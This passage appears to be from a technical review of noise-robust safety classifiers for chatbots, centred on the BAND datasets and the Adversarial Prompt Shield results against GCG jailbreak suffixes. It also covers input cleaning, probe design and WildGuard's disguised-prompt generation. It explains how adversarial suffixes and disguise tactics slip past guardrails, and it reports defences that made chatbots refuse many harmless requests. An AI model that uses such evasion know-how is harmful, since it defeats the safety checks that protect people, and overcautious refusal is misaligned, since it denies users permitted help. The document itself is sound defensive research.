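| GPT-4o-mini, given definitions of the categories | 85.9 | 80.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| HerBERT, trained on 6,487 Polish examples | 92.7 | 91.3 |
| HerBERT, trained on about 143,500 more | 93.5 | 87.9 |

HerBERT, a small Polish version of BERT, lost only 1.4 points even though Krasnodębska and colleagues had not added this kind of noise to its training data. Its training texts came from the same collection as the test texts, which gave it an advantage over WildGuard, whose developers trained it on English. Adding translated examples from other datasets improved HerBERT's score on the original texts but lowered its score on the altered ones by 3.4 points, so a larger training set doesn't guarantee better performance on noisy text.

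The most detailed recent comparison is in Russian. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, trained a guardrail with 0.6 billion parameters on eight kinds of altered text and applied them to both harmful and harmless examples. They then compared it with fourteen other guardrails on ordinary and altered requests. The table shows five of the fifteen:

| Guardrail | False positives, ordinary → altered (%) | Misses, ordinary → altered (%) |
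|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 0.6B | 2 → 13 | 5 → 13 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 7 → 12 | 14 → 21 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 3 → 5 | 8 → 15 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 3 → 3 | 10 → 21 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 7 → 24 | 38 → 16 |

Of the fifteen models, HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the smallest share of altered harmful requests, but it flagged more than twice as many altered harmless ones as the larger Qwen3Guard did. Llama Guard 4 missed fewer harmful requests after the alterations than before, but its false alarms more than tripled, so it may have become more likely to flag any unusual text.

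HiveTraceGuard-Pro did worst on harmless requests typed with the keyboard set to the wrong language, which turns Russian words into strings of unrelated letters. Its false-positive rate was 26.2% on these requests, compared with 1.6% on ordinary ones, even though its training data included requests altered this way. Training a small model on altered harmless examples doesn't ensure that it can read the altered text.

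The comparison is limited evidence that training on altered text helps. The guardrails differ in many other ways. Oblakov and colleagues built the test set themselves and used it during development, and five of the test set's eight kinds of alteration also appeared in the training data.

### Cleaning the input instead

Software could exactly recover text typed with the wrong keyboard setting, because each key produces one known letter in each language. HiveTraceGuard-Pro has no such step. A program can also clean a message before classification by removing stray symbols, turning look-alike characters back into ordinary letters and correcting the spelling. This doesn't require retraining, and the classifier treats ordinary text as before, as long as the cleaning doesn't change it.

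Cleaning can work perfectly on the noise it was designed for and fail on similar noise. Wang and colleagues found that Baidu's commercial moderation software caught every toxic message with inserted symbols such as asterisks. It missed 12.1% of abusive messages and 49.3% of spam when the inserted characters were ordinary letters. Wang and colleagues attribute the success with symbols to rules in a Baidu patent for removing unusual characters. Google's Perspective missed 57.1% of the abusive messages with inserted symbols.

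Cleaning can also damage legitimate text. Removing symbols would break computer code, and converting Greek letters to Latin ones would garble Greek text. Correcting spelling requires guessing what the writer meant, as in the "duck" example. Cleaning characters also doesn't help detect a toxic paraphrase or a toxic sentence inside a long harmless passage.

The denoiser built by Kurita and colleagues learns to clean text, so their experiment allows a rough comparison between cleaning and adversarial training. The denoiser with ordinary training caught 59.7% of altered toxic comments, while BERT with adversarial training caught 76.5%. BERT also had a higher AUC (0.940 compared with 0.918), so a lower threshold doesn't fully explain its advantage. But the adversarial training was designed with knowledge of which words the test would disguise. It makes sense to clean away changes that software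 can undo without guessing, and to use altered training data for the rest.

For probes, changing the token position whose activations the classifier uses can work better than either. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe to detect malicious messages from the chatbot's activations at the last token. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 97.4% of malicious messages. When messages had an average of about three small typing errors added, mostly near the end, it caught 85.4%. A typo sharply changes the activations at its own position, but most of the effect disappears within about ten tokens.

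After training on messages with typos, the probe's detection rate was still 3.7 percentage points below its original level. The researchers then added a short fixed text after the user's message, in a separate branch of the computation hidden from the user, and applied the probe to the activations there. This reduced the gap to 0.6 points.

Typos throughout the message are harder to avoid in this way. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, a probe that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8 points, compared with only 0.3 when the typos were near the end. The designs that lost the least, which give more weight to particular tokens, still lost about 3.8 points.

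## How the BAND datasets add random words to dialogues

In *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023) created the Bot Adversarial Noisy Dialogue (BAND) datasets by appending random words to dialogues that already had labels. The random words stand in for adversarial suffixes, which are strings, often meaningless, that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make a chatbot comply. Zou and colleagues had published a method for finding such suffixes automatically, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in 2023. Each GCG search takes a lot of computing time, so Kim and colleagues used random words to produce training data with less computation.

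The three researchers, at the University of California, Irvine, published the work as a preprint and then as a revised workshop paper in 2024. "BAND Random" refers to a different procedure in each version.

### The seed dialogues

Kim and colleagues took their seeds from five existing collections:

| Collection | Kind of input | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia Toxic Comments | Single message | 201,081 | 22,468 |
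| Build it Break it Fix it, standard | Single message | 27,000 | 3,000 |
| Build it Break it Fix it, adversarial | Single message | 27,000 | 3,000 |
| Build it Break it Fix it, multi-turn | Dialogue | 27,000 | 3,000 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | Dialogue | 47,942 | 30,932 |
| Anthropic Red-Team Attempts | Dialogue | 16,475 | 22,486 |
| AdvBench | Single message | 0 | 520 |

Crowdworkers produced the Build it Break it Fix it and Bot-Adversarial collections in the projects described earlier. AdvBench is a list of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues used to test their suffixes. Excluding AdvBench, the collections contain 431,384 examples, about 20% of them unsafe. These counts include the validation and test sets. For instance, Xu and colleagues assigned 69,274 of the 78,874 Bot-Adversarial examples to training.

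The collections differ in what counts as one example. In Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, each message from a person or a chatbot forms an example with the conversation before it. Anthropic's collection records about 39,000 attempts to get harmful output from chatbots, which matches the number of examples in the table, so each conversation apparently has only one label. Kim and colleagues derived that label from a five-point rating. These conversations have up to 86 turns, but the classifier receives only the last eight, so the reason for an "unsafe" label may lie in the earlier turns.

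### Where the noise goes

Kim and colleagues compared windows of four, six and eight messages and chose eight because it gave the best average unsafe F1. They did not try a longer window.

Each message in the window carries a speaker tag, "Human" or "Assistant", and the messages are joined into one text. A message with no surrounding conversation gets the "Human" tag. Both speakers in the Build it Break it Fix it dialogues were people, and neither paper explains which one is tagged "Assistant".

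The noise goes after the single message or, in a dialogue, after the last message, which is the one to be labelled. Earlier messages are unchanged. The preprint sometimes calls the noise a "prefix", but in all its examples the noise comes at the end.

The random words sometimes follow a chatbot's message, when that message is the last in the dialogue. One of the preprint's examples has ten random words after a chatbot's reply, and about half of the Bot-Adversarial messages come from chatbots. A user can add an attack suffix only to their own message, so these examples don't resemble the attack that BAND is meant to prepare the classifier for.

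### Three recipes and a fourth

The preprint describes three ways to add noise. "Random" adds ten random words separated by spaces. "WP_10", short for "word and punctuation", adds ten items, each with an equal chance of being a word or a punctuation mark. "WP_20" does the same with twenty. The workshop paper describes one random method, which adds twenty randomly selected strings.

Suppose a user writes that a fern has brown leaves, the chatbot suggests more water, and the user replies, "Thanks, I will water it on Mondays". The first two messages stay the same under every recipe. The last one might become:

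| Recipe | Last message |
|---|---|
| No noise | Thanks, I will water it on Mondays |
| Random (preprint) | Thanks, I will water it on Mondays ladle quorum bright fjord tapestry seven molten otter hinge parsley |
| WP_10 | Thanks, I will water it on Mondays % ladle ( fjord otter = ; hinge # parsley |
| WP_20 | Thanks, I will water it on Mondays ladle ) % quorum tapestry : { otter ? molten bright ; = hinge parsley # fjord seven ! - |
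| Random (workshop paper) | Thanks, I will water it on Mondays otter : quorum # ; velvet ( anchor % = moss { lantern ? ) gravel ! - copper , |

All five versions keep the label "safe".

WP_10 suffixes vary in word count because each item is drawn independently. They average five words, and about 89% have between three and seven. WP_20 suffixes average ten words. Of the preprint's three recipes, WP_20 most closely resembles optimised suffixes, which are twenty tokens long and usually contain punctuation.

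The workshop paper's recipe is harder to reproduce. Kim and colleagues describe a suffix of twenty strings, but both printed examples have ten items, a mix of words and punctuation as in WP_10. They also don't give the probability of drawing a word. The code and datasets they released with the paper are the best starting point for an exact copy.

### Where the words come from

For the preprint, the random words came from Wordnik, an online dictionary that lets other programs request words. Many are rare, such as "heterodoxal", "soyfoods" and "kotuku" in the printed examples.

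Robert Burdick complained in a 2011 forum thread, *Random Words API not returning real words*, that most of the words he received from the service were nonsense, and Wordnik's Tony Tam suggested setting a minimum frequency. HexDocs' *Wordnik.Words.RandomWords*, the documentation for a program that uses the service, also lists settings for word length and part of speech. Kim and colleagues don't report which settings they used.

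The same settings might not reproduce the BAND datasets' random words today. In *Getting 404s*, a thread Edward Banner started in August 2024, Erin McKean of Wordnik wrote that the service had recently changed to return fewer "less-wordlike words".

The choice of words could affect what the classifier learns. DistilBERT, the language model inside it, splits a rare word into several pieces, so ten rare words make a longer suffix than ten common ones. Common words, like "anvil" and "thunder" in the tomato-sauce example, are also more likely to be associated with harm or safety. A classifier that has learned to disregard "heterodoxal" may still react to "knife". Drawing the words from a fixed, published list would make the data reproducible and let researchers test these effects.

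### Labels without a check

Kim and colleagues add noise to both safe and unsafe examples and give each altered copy the same label as its seed. With one copy per seed, a equals b in the earlier formula, so the classifier can't use the presence of random words to predict harm.

Neither paper reports checking the altered copies, whereas Kurita and colleagues had people rate 200 comments before and after alteration. A check is less necessary here because the noise leaves every word of the seed in place and a person can still read it.

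Some labels could still be wrong, because a random word can itself be offensive. HexDocs lists no setting that excludes offensive words. If one word in a thousand were offensive, about 1% of ten-word suffixes would contain at least one, and about 3,500 of the 346,498 safe seeds would produce a copy with a doubtful label. The true rate is unknown. A program could replace any suffix words that appear on a list of slurs. Mistakes in the original labels also carry over to the copies.

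A harmful request may also no longer get a harmful answer when noise follows it. In the preprint's tests, chatbots sometimes replied to such requests that they did not understand. The label "unsafe" is still correct if it describes what the user is asking for, as it does in the seed collections. It is less clearly correct if it means that the message would get a harmful answer.

### Imitating optimised suffixes

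Random words look different from the suffixes that GCG finds, which often contain fragments of words and runs of symbols. The workshop paper therefore adds a second variant, BAND Pseudo. GCG improves a suffix over as many as 500 rounds, using the chatbot's gradients to estimate how changes to the input would affect the output. BAND Pseudo stops after one round. Its suffixes resemble optimised ones but may be less effective at making a chatbot comply, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

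They measured the average time to produce one suffix, in seconds, on a computer with one high-end graphics processor:

| Kind of suffix | Vicuna | Falcon | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Pseudo | 1.75 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Fully optimised | 98.48 | 61.39 | 102.38 |

The suffixes were aimed at the chatbots Vicuna, Falcon and Guanaco. The last row is for suffixes fitted to a single request. According to the preprint, a suffix that works on many requests and several chatbots can take more than ten days to generate on multiple processors.

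For the workshop paper, Kim and colleagues made seven altered copies of each AdvBench request and one of each remaining seed. The 520 AdvBench requests therefore require 3,640 suffixes. At the measured speeds, generating them would take at most about six minutes with random strings, around two hours with Pseudo, and between 62 and 104 hours with full optimisation. Fully optimising one suffix for each of the other 431,384 examples would take between 307 and 511 days.

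Most of the seed examples could not have optimised suffixes, because the search for a suffix needs a target harmful answer and a rude Wikipedia comment, for example, contains no request for one. Kim and colleagues therefore used Pseudo suffixes only on AdvBench and added random suffixes to the other seeds.

Every AdvBench request is harmful, so every Pseudo suffix in the training data follows a harmful request, which is the problem that adding noise to both classes was supposed to prevent. In the earlier formula, b is zero for this kind of noise. The classifier could learn to treat strings of word fragments as a sign of harm and then flag harmless questions that end with them. Adding Pseudo suffixes to harmless requests too would remove this signal. Those suffixes could be copied from the AdvBench requests, since a harmless request has no harmful answer to optimise for.

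### The classifier

Kim and colleagues built their classifier, Adversarial Prompt Shield, on DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller than BERT and retains about 97% of its performance. DistilBERT converts the joined messages into a list of numbers that represents the whole text. Two small added layers turn this list into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means unsafe. During training, the first of these layers randomly switches off 30% of its values at each step. This technique, called dropout, makes the classifier less likely to memorise its examples.

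DistilBERT can read at most 512 tokens at once, and eight long messages may exceed that. Neither paper explains how the researchers shortened such inputs. Software often cuts text from the end, which would remove the noise and perhaps also the message to be labelled, so a rebuilt version should cut the oldest messages first.

Safe examples outnumber unsafe ones by about four to one, so a classifier could reach 80% accuracy by calling everything safe. To counter this, Kim and colleagues gave the classes different weights in the loss. If q is the classifier's score and y is 1 for an unsafe example and 0 for a safe one, a weighted loss of this kind is:

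L = −[ w · y · log q + (1 − y) · log(1 − q) ]

The papers don't give the weight w. A common choice is the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, which is about 4.1 here. Suppose the classifier gives an unsafe message a score of 0.2 and a safe message a score of 0.8, so it is equally wrong about both. Each message would add 1.61 to the loss without the weight, which raises the unsafe message's contribution to 6.6. The weight therefore pushes the classifier to catch more unsafe messages, but usually also leads to more false alarms.

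The researchers also used early stopping, which ends training when performance on a separate validation set stops improving. Like Xu and colleagues, they measured that performance by unsafe F1, which is zero for a classifier that labels everything safe. They don't report whether the validation messages contained noise. If there was none, early stopping would have favoured the version that did best on ordinary messages, which may not be the one that does best on noisy ones.

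### What BAND leaves out

BAND adds noise only at the end of the input. None of its recipes changes letters inside a word or alters an earlier message in the conversation. Because nothing meaningful follows the noise in the altered copies, a classifier could learn to disregard everything after the first few random words, and it might then miss a harmful request that came later in the message. Kim and colleagues suggest placing noise at random positions in future versions, which would test for this weakness and might also correct it.

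Some later defences also rely on the position of the noise. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) assumes that the attacker can only add text after the user's prompt, and proposes detecting and neutralising this suffix before it can influence the chatbot.

BAND leaves the wording and meaning of the seed dialogues unchanged, so it adds no paraphrases of harmful requests and no harmful requests disguised as stories or professional questions. The classifier trains on the same requests with different endings, so it can't learn from the added data to recognise a kind of harm that the seeds lack.

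## What training on BAND did to a classifier

For both the preprint and the workshop paper, Kim and colleagues trained the same small classifier, Adversarial Prompt Shield (APS), with and without the noisy copies to find out what the copies contribute. Each time, they measured unsafe F1 on plain and noised messages, then placed the classifiers in front of three chatbots, Vicuna, Falcon and Guanaco, and counted successful attacks.

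All three chatbots date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. There seems to be no published replication with newer models, so the results are better evidence about the method than about how much protection a classifier would give today.

### Plain and noised messages

The researchers compared APS with OpenAI's Moderation service and with the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) classifier, which Xu and colleagues had trained on crowdworkers' attacks. The BAD classifier has 311 million parameters, nearly five times as many as APS. The table gives the average unsafe F1, in percent, first on plain messages and then on the same messages with random words or strings at the end:

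| Classifier | Preprint, plain → noised | Workshop paper, plain → noised |
|---|---|---|
| BAD classifier | 72.3 → 39.6 | 70.5 → 47.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 38.9 → 38.5 | 51.0 → 50.8 |
| APS without BAND | 77.1 → 52.6 | 73.9 → 60.4 |
| APS with Random | 75.2 → 74.2 | 73.5 → 73.4 |
| APS with WP_10 | 74.1 → 71.1 | – |
| APS with WP_20 | 75.0 → 73.3 | – |
| APS with Pseudo | – | 73.4 → 73.2 |

Noise lowered the score of APS without BAND by 24.5 points in the preprint and 13.5 in the workshop paper. With BAND, the largest loss was 3 points.

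The two columns differ partly because Kim and colleagues calculated the averages differently. They counted the seven test collections equally in the preprint but weighted them by size in the workshop paper. APS without BAND has the same seven scores on plain messages in both versions, so it is presumably the same trained classifier, but its average is 77.1 in the preprint and 73.9 in the workshop paper. Weighting also makes the noise look less harmful, because the noise did the most damage on the smaller collections. Without weighting, the noise would lower the workshop paper's average from 77.1 to 47.3.

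These are in-distribution tests. In the workshop paper, the training and test noise are generated the same way. In the preprint, the test noise is always ten random words, which exactly matches only the "Random" training data. The version of APS trained on that data also did best on the noised messages. The results show that a classifier can learn to cope with random text at the end of a message when its developers know to expect it.

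Noise hardly changed the scores of OpenAI's service, but they were already low. This may partly reflect a different definition of harm, since the service looks for categories such as hate and harassment. OpenAI also updated the service in August 2023, and its score on plain Wikipedia comments was 74.8% in the preprint but 62.1% in the workshop paper.

### Gains and losses on each collection

The averages conceal large differences between collections. These are the workshop paper's F1 scores for APS without BAND and with random noise in its training data:

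| Test collection | Without BAND, plain | Without BAND, noised | With BAND, plain | With BAND, noised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 64.3 | 63.3 | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| Build it Break it Fix it, standard | 87.1 | 54.6 | 90.0 | 88.8 |
| Build it Break it Fix it, adversarial | 82.2 | 18.8 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Build it Break it Fix it, multi-turn | 57.7 | 20.2 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 74.9 | 55.7 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
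| Anthropic Red-Team Attempts | 81.1 | 76.2 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| AdvBench | 92.2 | 42.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Noise hardly affected performance on the Wikipedia comments but ruined it on the messages that crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier. On those messages with noise, APS without BAND had an F1 of 18.8%. A program that flagged every message would score 18.2%, since about a tenth of them are offensive. Training on BAND raised the F1 to 75.6%, the largest gain on any collection known to be in both classifiers' training data.

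The clearest loss was also on the same crowdworkers' messages, where training on BAND without noise lowered F1 from 82.2% to 76.5%. Across the two versions, Kim and colleagues trained five classifiers on BAND data, and four of them lost between 3.1 and 5.7 points on these messages. The fifth, trained with WP_20, scored the same as APS without BAND. All five improved on the standard messages from the same project, by 2.2 to 4.2 points, so BAND didn't make the classifier worse on all plain text, although Kim and colleagues liken the small drop in the average to the known tradeoff between robustness and accuracy on ordinary inputs. The loss was concentrated on messages in which people had avoided obvious offensive words, which should matter most to a developer worried about human attackers.

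It is also unclear how much of each change the noise caused. Adding one altered copy of every seed doubles the training data, so the classifier trains on each message twice, once with noise. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the amount of data constant. Another possible control would be to train APS on two unaltered copies of each seed.

### Requests from outside the training data

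In the preprint, Kim and colleagues used AdvBench's 520 harmful requests only for testing, so the results on them show how BAND affects a classifier's performance on requests from a collection it wasn't trained on.

Every AdvBench request is harmful, so every flag is correct and precision is 100%. Recall then follows directly from F1:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

An F1 of 92.2% means a recall of 0.922 / 1.078, or 85.5%. Converted in this way, the preprint's scores give the following shares of missed requests:

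| Training data | F1, plain | F1, with ten random words | Missed, plain (%) | Missed, with ten random words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without BAND | 92.2 | 78.1 | 14 | 36 |
| Random | 82.1 | 77.6 | 30 | 37 |
| WP_10 | 76.6 | 71.0 | 38 | 45 |
| WP_20 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 34 | 35 |

All three classifiers trained on BAND missed more than twice as many plain requests as the one trained without it. None of them did noticeably better on the noised requests, and the WP_10 version did worse. The gap between plain and noised performance shrank mainly because performance on plain requests fell, so judging robustness by that gap alone would make BAND seem helpful here.

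The chatbot tests show the same pattern. Falcon answered 61.5% of plain AdvBench requests with no classifier, 9.6% behind APS trained without BAND, and between 20.4% and 23.0% behind the three versions trained on BAND. With random words added to the requests, it answered 18.5% behind APS trained without BAND and between 17.0% and 23.7% behind the other three.

Ten random words may have been too mild a test for BAND to show a benefit. In the workshop paper, where the noise was longer and included punctuation, the F1 of APS without BAND on AdvBench fell to 42.6%, so it missed about 73% of the requests. But the classifiers trained on BAND for that paper had also been trained on AdvBench, so neither version shows how well BAND protects against this stronger noise on unfamiliar requests.

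Chance may also have contributed to the losses on plain requests. The workshop paper's results come from one training run for each APS classifier, and the preprint reports no repeated runs either. Vidgen and colleagues' training runs differed by about one point. A difference of that size would be enough to hide or reverse the drop in the workshop paper's plain average from 73.9 to 73.5, but it couldn't explain the gain of 13 points on noised text.

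AdvBench scores may vary much more. When Kim and colleagues compared context windows, APS scored 61.7% with a window of four messages, 87.6% with six and about 92% with eight. An AdvBench request is a single message, so the classifier gets the same input at test time with any of these windows, and the differences must come from training. A longer window may help the classifier learn from the opening requests in Anthropic's dialogues, but the differences could also be due to random variation.

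The researchers also chose the window by its average score on the test sets, and AdvBench strongly influenced the choice. Without it, the preprint's average would have been slightly higher for six messages than for eight (74.7% compared with 74.6%). Choosing the highest of several scores tends to favour a lucky run, so 92.2% may be a little too high as a baseline. All three BAND classifiers scored well below it, so a real loss is likely, but estimating its size would require repeated runs.

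### Optimised suffixes in the preprint

None of the preprint's classifiers trained on optimised suffixes, so these were a held-out attack. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests with optimised suffixes that succeeded, in percent:

| Classifier | Vicuna | Falcon | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 88.7 | 61.3 |
| BAD classifier | 83.7 | 75.6 | 54.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 84.6 | 82.9 | 57.3 |
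| APS without BAND | 67.0 | 51.7 | 43.5 |
| APS with Random | 61.3 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| APS with WP_10 | 48.5 | 38.5 | 26.3 |
| APS with WP_20 | 40.0 | 28.0 | 24.8 |

The WP_20 version reduced the attack success rate by 18.7 to 27.0 percentage points more than APS without BAND did, which is the best evidence that BAND helps against a real attack. Between a quarter and two fifths of the attacks still succeeded.

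The reduction of up to 60% reported in the preprint's abstract is the fall from 88.7% to 28.0% on Falcon. Of that fall, 37.0 points came from putting APS without BAND in front of the chatbot, and the other 23.7 came from the WP_20 noise.

The more closely the training noise resembled the optimised suffixes in length and punctuation, the better the classifier did. Ten random words helped least, ten words and punctuation marks helped more, and twenty helped most. The order is the same for all three chatbots, but this is weaker support than three independent tests would give, because each chatbot was tested with the same three trained classifiers. An unusually good training run for WP_20 would have raised its results with every chatbot.

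Kim and colleagues measured success crudely, counting an attack as successful unless the response contained one of 29 phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". When they read 100 of Vicuna's responses in full, they changed 27 of the labels. They reclassified 11 successes as failures, including responses that promised the requested content but did not deliver it, and 16 failures as successes, including harmful instructions accompanied by a warning. The net change was only five more successes, so Vicuna's overall success rates may be roughly right even though many individual labels are wrong. They didn't report a similar check for the other two chatbots.

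### Optimised suffixes in the workshop paper

The workshop paper's results are much more impressive:

| Classifier | Vicuna | Falcon | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 44.9 | 35.6 |
| BAD classifier | 22.8 | 41.0 | 32.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 22.8 | 43.3 | 33.3 |
| APS with Random | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| APS with Pseudo | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| APS trained on optimised suffixes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

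Kim and colleagues conclude that training on noise, which takes little compute to generate, protects a classifier about as well as training on optimised suffixes. APS with Random was trained without any optimised suffixes, yet it let through only a few more attacks than the version trained on them.

The unprotected rates are much lower than in the preprint, partly because the researchers changed how they judged success. They replaced the list of refusal phrases with a RoBERTa language model trained to recognise harmful answers. They also allowed responses of up to 512 tokens instead of 100. The choice of judge can change the measured rate considerably. *Context Misleads LLMs* (Kim and Harris, 2025), a later paper by two of the three researchers, applied both kinds of judge to attacks on a newer version of Vicuna. Optimised suffixes succeeded 98% of the time according to a list of refusal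 phrases and 76% according to a language model. For an attack that hides the request inside another task, the rates were 100% and 26%.

But the change of judge can't explain why APS did so much better in the workshop paper. Dividing the attack success rate with a classifier by the rate without it gives the share of otherwise successful attacks that the classifier let through. For the BAD classifier, this share was between 85% and 92% in the preprint and about 91% in the workshop paper, so the new judge and settings made little difference to the BAD classifier's share. For APS, the share was between 32% and 44% with the best version in the preprint, and between 3% and 8% with APS with Random in the workshop paper.

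A more likely explanation is that the training data now included noised copies of AdvBench requests. A classifier could then do well by recognising those requests, or similar ones, regardless of what followed them. Its F1 on plain AdvBench requests also rose to 100.0%, whereas in the preprint BAND had lowered it from 92.2% to between 76.6% and 82.1%.

It is unclear whether the test used the same requests as the training. The workshop paper does not describe splitting AdvBench's 520 requests into training and test sets, but its percentages suggest a test of 312 attacks. A success rate of 1.28% equals 4 of 312, and 0.3% equals 1 of 312, while neither matches a whole number out of 520. The other rates in the chatbot tests also fit 312, if some were rounded down. The researchers may have tested 312 of the requests and trained on the rest, or tested 104 requests, an ordinary 20% test set, with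 three suffixes each. Either arrangement would be compatible with a proper split.

In the workshop paper, OpenAI's service has an F1 score of 19.4% on plain AdvBench requests. That score fits 56 detections among 520 requests but no whole number of detections among 312 or 104, which suggests that the researchers tested the service on all 520. If they tested every classifier on the same requests, APS's perfect score on AdvBench includes requests from its training data.

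Even with a clean split, the test would be much easier than the preprint's. The requests would be new, but the classifier would have trained on many other requests from the same short list of harmful commands, all labeled "unsafe".

This also weakens the comparison with the classifier trained on optimised suffixes. All three APS versions in the table were trained on AdvBench, so all three could do well for the same reason, and the type of suffix might hardly matter. A useful control would be a classifier trained on plain AdvBench requests without suffixes. In the preprint, the researchers also tested APS without BAND in front of the chatbots, but they did not repeat this test for the workshop paper, so the reduction of up to 44.9% in its abstract can't be attributed to the noise. The preprint's results are weaker, but they are better evidence of what BAND does.

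### False alarms that AdvBench cannot show

APS with Pseudo scored an F1 of 100.0% on AdvBench, and no attack succeeded on any chatbot with any kind of suffix. A program that blocked every message would get the same results, because AdvBench contains no harmless requests to block by mistake.

The classifier's scores on the other collections show that it didn't block everything. It scored 63.6% on plain Wikipedia comments and 64.0% on noised ones, where flagging every comment would score about 18%. Random strings alone therefore didn't cause it to flag messages indiscriminately. But those collections contain no harmless messages with Pseudo or optimised suffixes, so the scores can't show whether it learned to flag the suffixes themselves. The researchers could test this by attaching the same suffixes to harmless questions and counting how many it flags.

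Ordinary users rarely type strings like these, but they do paste code, numbers and damaged text into chatbots. Perplexity filters, an alternative defence, block text to which a language model assigns low probability. Kim and colleagues raise the concern that nobody had examined how these filters handle code and numbers, but their own tests don't answer that question for APS either.

Unsafe F1 also leaves the number of false alarms uncertain on collections that do contain harmless messages. APS with Random scored 65.7% on Wikipedia comments, which could mean precision and recall of about 66% each, or recall of 90% with precision of 52%. About a third of the flags would be wrong in the first case and nearly half in the second. Neither version of the paper reports precision or recall separately, so readers can't tell whether BAND reduced misses but increased false alarms.

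Defences can rank differently when tests include harmless requests as well as attacks. Kim and Harris measured how often a protected chatbot answered ordinary requests better than an older OpenAI model did. One defence they tested, Intention Analysis, has the chatbot examine the user's prompt before answering. With Llama 2, it reduced the success rate of every attack they tested it on to 0%, but the chatbot's share of better answers fell from 62% to 1%.

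A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, and recognising this requires measuring its performance on both harmless and harmful prompts. Young found that Llama Guard models accepted 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but detected only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones.

More attack data can also make a system too cautious. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) trained a chatbot on mixtures containing 11%, 15% or 16% attack data and found that a larger share made the chatbot more robust but also led it to refuse more harmless requests. The study retrained the chatbot itself, so the result may not apply to a separate classifier like APS, but it is a reason for developers to measure false alarms whenever they add attack data.

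### Random noise in later work

Kim and Harris later used random noise to train a language model with 70 billion parameters to remove distracting text from a prompt and pass only the main request to the chatbot. Unlike APS, this model blocks nothing and relies on the chatbot's safety training to refuse harmful requests.

Of the 800 training examples, 400 were noised copies of 20 harmful questions. The researchers inserted random tokens, equal to 20% of the question's length, at a random position in each question, not just at the end as in BAND. Another 200 examples combined the harmful questions with ten human-written jailbreak templates, and the last 200 were ordinary harmless prompts that the model had to leave unchanged.

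Kim and Harris excluded the training questions and templates from the test, which avoids the uncertainty about AdvBench. They tested six kinds of attack with 50 prompts each. According to the language-model judge, the filter reduced the success rate of optimised suffixes against Vicuna from 76% to 12%, and the chatbot's performance on ordinary requests stayed at 59%. The filter learned from all three kinds of example, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of random noise.

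The training data again linked noise with harm, because the researchers added random tokens only to harmful questions. They also taught the model to explain each noisy prompt as an attempt to hide harmful intentions. A mistake may matter less here than in a classifier, since removing gibberish from a harmless question still leaves a question the chatbot can answer. But the filter might also remove code or unfamiliar names the user needs, and a test on ordinary prompts might not reveal this.

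Newer guardrails are still sensitive to added text, even when that text is coherent. Many chatbots receive documents retrieved from a database along with the user's question (retrieval-augmented generation). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested the effect of adding such documents to the inputs of guardrails from the Llama Guard and GPT-oss families. The guardrails that check users' questions changed their verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average (range 3% to 24%). About 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. BAND has no examples with coherent documents added, and learning to ignore random words may not teach a classifier which parts of a meaningful text to ignore.

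## WildGuard's generated pairs of disguised harmful and harmless prompts

Appending random words to a harmful request leaves the request in plain view. For the classifier WildGuard, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, instead had a language model rewrite each request as fluent text that conceals its purpose. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced this method, measured how natural such attacks look by their perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Successful rewritten attacks on Vicuna had an average perplexity of 8.65, compared with about 4,063 for GCG attacks, so a perplexity filter would be unlikely to stop the rewritten ones.

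Earlier classifiers performed poorly on disguised prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 85.6% on the plain prompts in WildGuard's test set but 46.1% on the disguised ones.

### Plain prompts and harmless look-alikes

Rao and colleagues started from 13 kinds of harm in four groups: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. They listed narrower topics by hand, such as body shaming under stereotypes, and had GPT-4 write specific, realistic requests about each one. A program then removed prompts whose wording overlapped heavily with others.

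GPT-4 also wrote two kinds of harmless prompts. The first kind only sounds dangerous, such as "What's the best way to fire away with questions in a debate?" or a request for the social security number of Captain Ahab from *Moby Dick*. These prompts follow the ten categories of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse by mistake. The second kind discusses sensitive subjects safely.

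### Disguises taken from real conversations

The rewriting method, WildTeaming, reuses tactics from real users. Its developers searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for exchanges that OpenAI's Moderation service flagged. They sent the prompts from these exchanges to a lightly safety-trained chatbot and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful answer. They identified 35 tactics by reading about 200 of the kept prompts. GPT-4 then separated the underlying request from the tactics in every kept prompt and added any tactics missing from the list.

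This produced 105,438 instances of tactics, which the researchers merged into 5,688 groups of tactics with similar definitions. The average prompt used about six tactics, compared with fewer than two in a sample of 500 prompts from Anthropic's public safety training data.

To disguise a prompt, Rao and colleagues drew two to seven tactics at random and had a language model rewrite the prompt using them. There are about 16 million ways to choose just two of the 5,688 groups of tactics, so few training prompts should share the same combination.

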